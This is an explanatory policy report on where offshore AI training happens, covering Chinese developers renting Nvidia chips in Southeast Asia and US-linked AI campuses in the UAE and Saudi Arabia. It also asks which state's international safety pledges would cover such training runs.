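# Offshore AI training in Gulf and Southeast Asian data centers, and which state's commitments would cover it

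## What is offshore training compute, and whose promises could cover it?

Offshore training compute is computing power that a developer uses to train an AI model in a country other than its own. Chinese companies reportedly rent Nvidia chips for this purpose in data centers in Malaysia, Thailand and nearby countries, and US companies are partners in very large AI campuses in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Governments have begun discussing with one another the risks of the most capable models, usually called frontier models, and some may one day pledge to report, limit or supervise their training. Such a pledge would be hard to apply to an offshore run, which may take place in one country, for a company from a second, on chips owned by a company from a third. It is not obvious which of the three states' pledges would cover the run.

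### What a training run needs

An AI language model is a very large file of numbers, and a training run is the computation that sets them. A cluster of specialized chips works through trillions of fragments of text, predicts what comes next, measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later predictions. Inference, which is running the finished model for users, can use the same chips, so a visitor to a data center could not tell from the machines alone whether they were being used for training or inference.

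A training run takes chips, electricity and time. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 Nvidia H100s, introduced in 2022, for 60 days. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, and servers, networking and cooling roughly double that, so the site needs about 14 megawatts and uses about 20 gigawatt-hours over the run. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. Real training runs achieve well under that rate; at 40 percent of it, this run would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The leading developers now train on much larger clusters.

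The chips have to sit close together, because they exchange results after every small step of the computation and delays would leave expensive hardware idle. The developer's engineers can work from far away, sending code and data over a network, starting the job, watching the error fall and copying the finished file home. Ten trillion text fragments at four bytes each come to 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives, and a model file containing a trillion numbers takes up about two terabytes. Using chips over a network without possessing them is called remote access, and every cloud customer does it. An engineer in Beijing or San Francisco can run a cluster in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi about as easily as one across the street.

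### The chain of parties

A chain of several companies connects the land where the chips sit to the people who want the model, and each company may come from a different state. The table lists a company for each link in a hypothetical training run.

| Party | Part in the run | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Leases out the site | A Malaysian property company |
| Data center operator | Runs the building, power and cooling | An Australian company |
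| Chip owner | Buys the servers and may lease them on | A Japanese leasing company |
| Cloud provider | Rents out computing time over the network | A Singaporean neocloud (a company whose main business is renting out AI chips) |
| Customer | Signs the rental contract and controls the job | A Singaporean subsidiary of the developer |
| Ultimate parent | Stands at the top of the customer's chain of ownership | An AI company in China |

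Besides the five states in the right-hand column, the United States also has an interest. Nvidia is a US company, and the US government claims some control over chips that embody US technology, even after they are sold. This link, chip origin, is separate from ownership, since the Japanese company owns these chips outright even though they are of US origin.

In many arrangements, one company fills most of these roles. When a large US developer trains at home, in its own building and on its own chips, every plausible rule assigns the training to the United States, so nobody needs to choose between the rules. The choice starts to matter when the roles are spread across countries.

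### Three rules for assigning a run

Under a territorial rule, a training run counts toward the pledge of the host state, where the chips are physically located. The invented run would count toward Malaysia's pledge, regardless of who rented or owned the chips.

Under a company-nationality rule, the run counts toward the pledge of the developer's home state, wherever it takes place. Here that state is China if the rule uses the nationality of the ultimate parent. If the rule used the nationality of the company that signed the rental contract, the run would count toward Singapore's pledge instead, so anyone drafting such a rule has to decide which company in the ownership chain determines nationality.

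Under a chip-ownership rule, a training run counts toward the pledge of the state whose national owns the chips. This run therefore counts toward Japan's pledge, even though the leasing company may never have learned who was using its servers or for what.

### What states have promised so far

In the main international declarations of 2026, no state has bound itself to report or limit training runs. The most widely signed of them, and the vaguest, is the statement of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed in February. According to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), it contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI and pointed to voluntary initiatives instead. A host state that signed it took on no duty about training.

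Norway and Finland led the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which came closer to the subject. The 21 September version, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), carries the names of leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. They called on companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They called on governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, and on UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, described this as a call for binding government oversight, which is stronger than the wording supports. The measures also apply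 mostly after training is over, so a state could carry out all of them without learning that a large training run was under way on its territory.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. The first signatories, listed in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), were six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The list grew the next day to include Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and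 security* (2026) shows, and by 23 November Macron was counting 18 heads of state and government, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results and share information about serious incidents. They set no common risk limits or deadlines. Stanciuc reported that the French group CeSIA considers the declaration too weak.

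Two passages in the French presidency's version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) touch on training. In one, developers promise mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control, "including during training and internal use". Companies make this pledge, so it applies in whatever country their chips are located. In the other, the signatories commit to compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognize "across the model lifecycle", a phrase broad enough to include training. Canada and Bahrain are both signatories, so if a Canadian developer trained a model in Bahrain, each state would have an authority with some claim to oversee the run, and the text provides no way to decide which is "competent". The omission is a little surprising because the opening lines note that frontier models "transcend national borders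 in their development, deployment and impact".

The most ambitious proposal so far came two weeks later. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, by urging member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to put independent, credible oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica reported that the elements he listed include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A transparency requirement could grow into a duty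 to report training runs, but for now Guterres is only asking states to start talks. He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to continue the effort.

The record of the states that host offshore compute, or may soon host much more of it, is thin:

- The UAE signed the September call. It also joined a French declaration in November, but that one concerns the protection of children, as The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reported, and has no bearing on training.
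- Singapore signed the September call too, and has been the most active of the five in proposing rules. Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that states should explore a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. Garekar likened this to the UN climate convention, a broad treaty that sets out principles and institutions for later action. Balakrishnan thought it too late to call for a halt to AI development. In October Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). A report of that kind follows an accident or a near miss, which an ordinary training run is not.
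- Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and Thailand do not appear among the September signatories.

None of the five is on the Dutch government's list for the Paris Call. One or more may be among the later signatories Macron counted, but signing would not oblige them to report or limit training runs. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 is a national export control and contains no commitment to other states.

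States have yet to make the pledges that could cover an offshore training run, which is a reason to settle early whose pledge would apply. If Guterres's timetable holds, diplomats will be drafting within months, and a text that refers only to "competent national authorities" would let each government decide which runs it is responsible for.

### Why the choice of rule matters

On 16 September, a few days before the call that Norway and Finland led, Guterres warned that voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem if they were isolated, uneven and impossible to verify (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Offshore compute makes uneven pauses easy to exploit, because a developer can avoid a limit by renting compute abroad and moving 40 terabytes of data, without moving its staff or building a factory there.

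A training run can go unreported even when every state involved has made a pledge and kept it. Suppose Malaysia and China had both promised to report all training runs above 10²⁵ operations, and the invented run, at twice that size, went ahead. If Malaysia read its promise as covering only Malaysian developers, and China read its promise as covering only data centers on Chinese soil, neither government would report the run.

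If Malaysia instead counts by territory and China by nationality, both report the run. An international register that added up the entries would then show 4 × 10²⁵ operations, although only 2 × 10²⁵ took place. If Japan also reported the run because a Japanese company owns the chips, the total would be 6 × 10²⁵.

The harm from double counting depends on the type of pledge. Under a reporting pledge it is mostly a nuisance, because a clerk can remove the duplicates if each entry gives the site, the developer and the dates. It is a bigger problem under a pledge to limit training. If states agreed to cap the computing power that each could devote to training in a year, one run would use up allowance in two or three countries at once, and each government would have strong reason to argue that the run should count against another's cap. Two supervisors could also give the developer conflicting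 orders, for example if one told it to pause and the other was content for it to continue.

A gap is worse in one respect, because the register would not show it. Incomplete membership also creates gaps, whichever rule states choose. If the nine states on the Dutch list for the Paris Call had promised to report training runs, only a chip-ownership rule would bring the invented run under a signatory's pledge, because the leasing company is Japanese and Japan is on the list. A territorial rule would assign the run to Malaysia and a company-nationality rule to China, and neither country is on the list. If the developer had rented Malaysian-owned chips instead, none of these rules would have covered the run.

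## What is known about Chinese companies training AI in Southeast Asia?

Real cases are harder to trace than the hypothetical one because outsiders rarely learn who all the parties are. Since 2025, reporters have described Chinese companies using Nvidia chips in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, mostly citing anonymous sources, though documents support a few of the details. The most prominent claim, about chips in Thailand, comes from a White House official who published no evidence when he made it.

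### Hard drives to Malaysia

*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), published in the Wall Street Journal in June 2025, is the fullest account and one of the earliest. It describes how four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The engineers' employer, an unnamed Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. The engineers loaded the data there to build a model and later went home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters, the numbers set during training.

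They flew because sending that much data over the internet could have taken months. Before the trip, colleagues in China spent more than eight weeks refining the data and adjusting the training program, because major changes would be hard once the data had left the country. This process was much more cumbersome than ordinary cloud use.

In July 2024 the developer had used the same data center through a Singaporean subsidiary. Late that year, as Nvidia and its vendors began auditing the end users of their chips more strictly, the data center asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company, which both thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. If a rule assigned nationality based on the company that signed the rental contract, the developer would have counted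 as Singaporean in 2024 and Malaysian in 2025, even though it used the same building. Applying a rule based on the ultimate parent would have required tracing ownership beyond the offshore holding company.

The job was probably modest by the standards of leading developers. Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, so 300 of them would hold about 2,400. If these were H100s, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations under the assumptions used for the hypothetical run, a quarter of that run's total, so a pledge to report every run above 10²⁵ operations would not have covered the job.

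Huang and Lin relied on people involved in the planning and on a corporate registry document, so there is stronger evidence for the Malaysian company's existence than for the training. Malaysia's trade ministry did not respond to their request for comment. A week later, the government said it was verifying the story, according to AFP's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

Huang and Lin also described two other arrangements in Malaysia. In one, a Beijing technology firm took over a lease on 200 AI servers that a data center had set aside for an American cloud company. In the other, a fund with customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia bought hundreds of Nvidia servers to lease out from a Malaysian data center. One investor, who put in $5 million, said the pitch was to "move fast before the rules tighten up". A chip-ownership rule would assign any AI those customers trained to the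 fund's home state.

### Larger clusters in Indonesia and Malaysia

The Journal later named a Chinese customer in Indonesia. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips operated by a Jakarta company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. They are Blackwell chips, one generation newer than the H100, and the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell them to Chinese companies. INF Tech rents the computing power and owns none of the 32 server racks.

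In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that two much bigger companies, Alibaba and TikTok's parent ByteDance, were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centers, including some in Singapore and Malaysia, according to TechSpot's summary. They leased capacity from non-Chinese operators that owned and ran the sites. The Financial Times cited unnamed people with direct knowledge of the deployments (two, according to Fudzilla's *Chinese firms get their Nvidia fix in Southeast Asia* (2025)). An unnamed Singapore data center operator called Southeast Asia "an obvious choice" and said the arrangement was "all legally compliant".

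ByteDance's next reported project was about fifteen times as large as the Malaysian or the Indonesian cluster. ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, on a plan to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia with roughly 36,000 chips in total, according to Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), which relayed a Journal story of 12 March based on people familiar with the matter. Aolani would buy the servers from Aivres, which assembles them around Nvidia chips, and the hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion. Some of the cluster could run finished models for ByteDance's many users outside China instead of training new ones.

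### Thailand and Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters. Moonshot ranked it just behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and US technology stocks fell sharply after the release.

Six days later Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged on X that Moonshot had acquired servers equipped with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and had accessed GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". In his view this broke US export rules. He also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which means training its own model on Claude's outputs.

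Headlines such as ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) tied the Thai chips to Kimi K3. Kratsios's quoted sentence refers more generally to Moonshot's "AI models", and the word "likely" suggests that even the US government was inferring what the chips were for. ChinaTechNews noted that he published no evidence. He also presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into Kimi K3, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeated Bloomberg's report that the White House had not coordinated the post with the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls.

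On 30 July, a person familiar with Moonshot told Bloomberg that the company had a channel to Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia, but did not say whether it was renting or buying them. Moonshot was also looking for more of these chips to train its next model. The report makes Moonshot's access to chips in the region fairly believable, but it provides little information about Kimi K3.

The same Bloomberg report identified Alibaba, one of Moonshot's largest investors, as a different source of much of Moonshot's computing power. According to The Next Web's account of the report, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on about 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba. A Reuters story carried by WDEZ more cautiously described the Alibaba cluster as a key portion of the computing power behind Moonshot's Kimi models. Several people close to Moonshot said the chips were H200s, an older type than Blackwell. Alibaba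 denied supplying H200s but confirmed that it had rented some Nvidia capacity to Moonshot, according to Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government squabble over what trained Kimi K3*.

Nobody has said publicly where Alibaba's 20,000 chips are. They may be in China, but The Next Web noted that Chinese cloud companies have sometimes rented restricted chips abroad from foreign owners and leased the capacity to customers at home. H200s calculate about as fast as H100s, so on the earlier assumptions 20,000 of them would perform 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 60 days. A run that size would exceed a threshold of 10²⁵, but under a territorial rule outsiders could not tell which state should have reported it.

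Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment on Kratsios's post. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian replied the next day in general terms, crediting China's AI progress to self-reliance and openness and objecting to the politicization of trade and technology, according to Caijing's August 2026 article *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* ("The risks of Chinese companies using Southeast Asian computing power are rising"). China's Ministry of Commerce later responded more directly and flatly rejected the distillation charge, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by the Georgetown research center CSET. Beijing called the accusations baseless and the threats of sanctions "technological bullying", according to DW. In these replies, as reported, Chinese officials neither confirmed nor denied that Moonshot used chips in Thailand.

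Kratsios did not name the operator of the Thai cluster either, and no later report has identified it convincingly. In a separate Thai case, Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that US officials had come to suspect that Nvidia chips had been smuggled to Alibaba through Thailand. The Star's version of the story, *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), discussed OBON, a Thai company behind the creation of the cloud provider Siam AI. Siam AI denied exporting US servers to China, according to Setboonsarng's *Thailand's SiamAI Denies Exporting US AI Servers to China*. Kratsios, by contrast, alleged that Moonshot was using chips that stayed in Thailand, and the reporting does not link the two cases.

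### Training, fine-tuning or inference

A pledge about training would not cover a company that rents chips abroad only to run a finished model, so it matters whether each cluster was for training models or only for running them.

| Case | Chips | Evidence | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed developer, Malaysia, 2025 | About 2,400, at eight per server | People involved, plus a registry document for the front company | Training |
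| INF Tech, Indonesia, 2025 | About 2,300 | Wall Street Journal investigation | AI for finance and health |
| Alibaba and ByteDance, Singapore and Malaysia, 2025 | Unknown | Unnamed people with direct knowledge | Training of large language models |
| ByteDance and Aolani, Malaysia, 2026 | About 36,000, planned | Unnamed people | Could be training or inference |
| Moonshot, Thailand, 2026 | Unknown | Allegation by Kratsios; one unnamed person confirms a channel through the region | "Likely" training |

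The first case is the clearest because the engineers brought in raw data and took out parameters, whereas a company that only wanted to run a model would have brought in the parameters. Several hundred gigabytes would hold at most a few hundred billion parameters at two bytes each, far fewer than Kimi K3 has.

The accounts rarely distinguish between training a model from scratch and fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training on a finished model. The Malaysian job could have been either, depending on whether the developer started from an existing model. A pledge with a threshold set in computing operations would avoid this problem, because it would apply to any job above the threshold, whatever the job was called. A pledge that covered only "new models" would give developers a reason to describe large jobs as fine-tuning.

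### "Train abroad, run at home"

Several people who work in data centers told Caijing that many Chinese AI companies had compromised by moving training, which needs the most computing power, to foreign data centers and keeping inference in China. The Chinese industry calls this 外训内推 (*wai xun nei tui*), roughly "train abroad, run at home".

The main motive is access to chips. US export controls have limited what Chinese laboratories can buy since 2022, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that they "talk about it all the time". The Financial Times' sources said the steady shift offshore began in April 2025, when Washington moved to tighten controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. People in the industry told Huang and Lin that smuggling had also become harder by mid-2025, partly because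 of US pressure on countries along the route.

Experts told Caijing that China has plenty of low- and mid-range computing power but too little of the high-end kind that very large training runs need. Caijing cited government figures that put the country's computing power for AI at 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026 (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second), with only 71.4 percent of its data center racks in use. Inference can run on smaller groups of weaker chips, so it is easier than training to keep in China.

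Training a model abroad and running it in China also makes practical sense, because training ends, while a popular model needs chips for as long as people use it. Once training is done, the company can copy the parameters home and let the lease lapse. One model can therefore fall under two states' international pledges at different stages. Under a territorial rule, Malaysia would be responsible for the training and China for running the model. An inspector in China who saw only the finished model might find no trace of the training run in any Chinese data center's records.

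Moonshot was an exception to this pattern because it looked for chips in Europe. It was in talks with at least one European data center about leasing clusters of 8,000 or more chips, mainly for inference, and also asked about capacity for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, which relayed a CNBC story in early November 2026. Moonshot may have lacked the chips to serve its users. Chan made a related point about the release of Kimi K3's weights, which is that releasing weights lets a model spread even when its developer lacks the hardware to serve everyone.

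### Which renting was lawful

Most of this renting was lawful before the United States announced its remote-access rule in November 2026. US export controls mainly covered goods that cross borders, and a customer in Shanghai who sends a job to a data center in Johor imports nothing. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described this as a loophole, since US law did not then restrict cloud providers from selling computing power to Chinese companies.

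Caijing listed three kinds of conduct that could still bring administrative or criminal penalties:

- A company on a US blacklist rents controlled computing power abroad without a license. The lists in question are the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organizations, and the Treasury's list of sanctioned persons.
- A company hides who controls it behind a foreign shell company, or gives a provider false documents to obtain computing power.
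- Someone smuggles controlled chips from abroad into China.

A Chinese company that acquires Blackwell servers, even for use abroad, breaks US rules in a way that a company renting them does not. A US memo in May 2026 reaffirmed the ban on selling Blackwells to Chinese companies. The two parts of Kratsios's allegation therefore differ legally. If Moonshot acquired GB300 servers, someone probably broke the law, but if it only rented time on GB300s in Thailand, the rental was probably legal. Bloomberg's source did not say whether Moonshot acquired or rented the servers.

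INF Tech was not on the Entity List, and the Tom's Hardware account gives no sign of false papers. The unnamed developer in Malaysia is harder to judge. The data center was not deceived, since it suggested the Malaysian company, but the purpose was to draw less attention from the companies that sold the chips. Whether that amounts to evasion would depend on what the developer or the data center told Nvidia's vendors, which is not public. US companies faced some risk even when their customers broke no rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration issued guidance warning them to take steps to prevent customers from using US chips to train Chinese models, Huang and Lin reported.

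The most serious charges involve smuggling. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two others with conspiring to divert Nvidia servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors said the company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and that a substantial portion went to China, according to the Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). The defendants have not been convicted. Chips diverted to China fall outside the subject of offshore training, because the training takes place in China.

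### A fast-growing market under US review

Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, is an example of the region's fast data center growth. Customers had contracted for less than 400 megawatts of capacity there at the end of 2023 and have since contracted for more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to Structure Research figures quoted by Caijing. The property firm Jones Lang LaSalle put total capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia at nearly 2 gigawatts in mid-2025. Contracted capacity can include buildings that do not exist yet, so the two firms' figures are not directly comparable.

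At about 14 megawatts per 10,000 H100s, 2.3 gigawatts could power around 1.6 million H100s. Johor could hold at most that many, and Chinese customers would account for only part of the total. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026), a New York Times article in Portuguese translation, reports that American technology companies are also spending billions of dollars on data centers in Malaysia. Some of the capacity will also run ordinary cloud services.

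Trade figures are little help in identifying Chinese customers. Huang and Lin found that Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in all of 2024, but customs data do not show who rents the chips. Nvidia's accounts are even harder to interpret. About 22 percent of its revenue is billed to Singapore, according to Caijing, but more than 99 percent of the equipment billed there goes elsewhere.

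In late July 2026, a few days after Kratsios's post, US officials opened a review to map the trade, Stanciuc reported. The review is run by the enforcement arm of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. It is drawing up two lists of countries. One covers those with black markets that send restricted chips into China, which is ordinary enforcement work. The other covers those where Chinese companies use such chips remotely. Tracking remote use was unusual because it was not illegal at the time. BIS had also built its powers around physical goods, and it was unclear whether it could police cloud contracts. If the second list becomes public, it may be the best available guide to which host states matter.

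On 12 November Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to secure Nvidia capacity overseas and that other companies had contacted data center operators about reserving it. Smaller laboratories were also considering reserving capacity, including by approaching large providers in Southeast Asia. They feared that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed would help a bill to regulate remote access pass the Senate. The people did not say how much capacity the companies had secured, so the report is better evidence that the companies were worried than that they had reserved much capacity.

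The United States announced the November rule soon afterwards. That same week, Moonshot dropped a $150 million agreement to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, according to two people cited in The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. This suggests that Moonshot had been renting, or was about to rent, in more than one Southeast Asian country. It also suggests that a developer may withdraw from a host state because of a US rule before the host state itself has acted.

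### How much Chinese training happens abroad

There is no reliable estimate of the share of Chinese frontier training that takes place abroad. Developers seldom publish where they train, data centers keep their customers' names confidential, and the subsidiaries that sign the contracts may not carry the parent's name. The known cases are the ones reporters happened to find, and reporters had good reason to look for offshore deals, so these cases may not be representative.

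The delivery company Meituan said that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese-made semiconductors, according to Fortune (2026). Other developers may use restricted American chips inside China. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official alleged that the AI laboratory DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which were probably in a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official did not say how the US government got this information. According to documents that Bloomberg obtained, Moonshot signed a deal to rent 32 servers with Blackwell B300 chips inside China, but the company disputes the documents (Stan, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, 2026).

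In November 2026, researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in six Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). The traces are useful evidence about hardware, but they cannot show where the models were trained, since the same chip should leave the same traces in Johor as in Inner Mongolia. Possible explanations include overseas data centers and smuggling.

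ByteDance's planned 36,000 chips in Malaysia would provide about 90 exaflops at 16-bit precision, or roughly 4 percent of China's official domestic total of 2,185 exaflops, if that total uses the same precision. But much of the domestic total consists of chips that nobody would choose for a frontier training run, so the cluster's share of the computing power suited to such runs would be higher, perhaps several times higher. One planned project does not show how much training happens abroad overall, and the public evidence is consistent with either a tenth or half of Chinese frontier training happening there.

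## Who will control the computing in the UAE and Saudi AI campuses?

The Southeast Asian cases mostly became public through leaks, and reporters had to work out who the customers were. In the Gulf, governments and companies announced the main parties, starting with President Trump's visit in May 2025. It is less clear who will decide what runs on the chips, how much of the planned capacity will be built, and whether anyone will use it to train models.

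### The UAE-US campus

On 15 May 2025 the presidents of the UAE and the United States attended the unveiling of an AI data center campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus was planned to have 5 gigawatts of capacity on 10 square miles, making it the largest such site outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data center known to the research group Epoch AI, draws about 1.2 gigawatts. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

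Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company that leads the project, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 is to build the campus and operate it with several US companies.

The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost about $30 billion. G42's partners in it are the US companies OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco and Japan's SoftBank, according to Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025). Khazna Data Centers, a G42 subsidiary, is developing the site, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). The companies named OpenAI and Oracle as the operators when they announced the cluster. Nvidia supplies the chips and Cisco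 the networking equipment. SoftBank is OpenAI and Oracle's partner in Stargate, the wider venture to build AI data centers, mostly in the United States.

Ownership of the chips is less certain. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the "likely" owner and OpenAI as the user, and notes that reported export agreements would let G42, Oracle or both acquire 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips per year. If Oracle owned some of the chips, a chip-ownership rule would split one cluster between the UAE and the United States.

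Control over any training run there would be split differently. Khazna's staff would control the buildings and the power supply, and the Emirati state could order them to cut the power. OpenAI's engineers would choose the jobs and could do so from San Francisco. Emirati officials would know how much electricity the site was using but would probably depend on OpenAI or Oracle to learn what the chips were computing.

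Plans for the other 4 gigawatts are much vaguer. In October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm about joining the campus, according to Semafor. Google and Microsoft would probably join as users of computing power, and the other three are chip designers.

### What Washington and Abu Dhabi agreed

The two governments reserved the campus's computing power for US hyperscalers (the few companies that run the largest cloud networks) and approved cloud providers. They also agreed to strengthen know-your-customer checks, which providers use to establish who a customer is and who is behind it. The UAE agreed to prevent the diversion of American technology. Under these terms, a Chinese developer could not rent directly from G42. It might still try to rent through an approved provider, and whether it succeeded would depend largely on how well the checks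 work.

The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, Reuters reported. In return it got access to Nvidia's chips. Funds from the region were also reportedly discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI itself, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). A small stake would not make OpenAI an Emirati company, but it would give the UAE a financial interest in its tenant.

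In November 2025 the United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 Blackwell GB300s to G42 and the same number to the Saudi company Humain, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Epoch AI expects the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE to hold the equivalent of about 253,000 H100s. That would take about 100,000 GB300s, since each does roughly 2.5 times the work of an H100. G42's 2025 approval covered only about a third of that number.

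A US rule of July 2026 removed most of this constraint. The rule, which BIS published in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), allows three groups in the UAE to receive advanced AI chips without a license:

- UAE government agencies, though not state-owned corporations.
- Eight US companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
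- G42 and its cloud business Core42, until 6 April 2027.

The final recipient and every end user of a license-free shipment must be on the approved list. Anyone else still needs a license or has to ask BIS for a place on the list. Anthropic, one of the leading US developers, is not on it. Approved companies are still subject to other US restrictions on end uses and end users.

G42 and Core42 must become US companies by the April deadline or apply again to keep their status. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that G42's executives have held preliminary talks with US companies about selling a majority stake. A sale could change the nationality of the chips' owner while the chips stay in place.

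The deadline gives Washington leverage, but mostly over future shipments. Once 100,000 chips are installed near Abu Dhabi, the US government can refuse replacements and newer models, and it can pressure OpenAI and Oracle, which are subject to US law. It has no equally direct way to switch off the machines. BIS stations an export control officer in the UAE to keep track of sensitive goods. But the published terms cover who receives the chips and who may use them, and the officer could confirm that every chip was where it should be without learning anything about the models trained on them.

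### Construction and the Iran war

The war that began in February 2026 changed the plans for the campus. Iran answered US and Israeli airstrikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March these attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has also been attacked.

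According to the Reuters story, Emirati officials are quietly redesigning the project. Four of the six people who described the changes said it would probably become a network of data centers spread across the country instead of a single campus. Officials are considering putting some facilities underground and the most sensitive ones, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. The redesign also includes electronic jamming equipment and interceptors for drones and missiles. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details.

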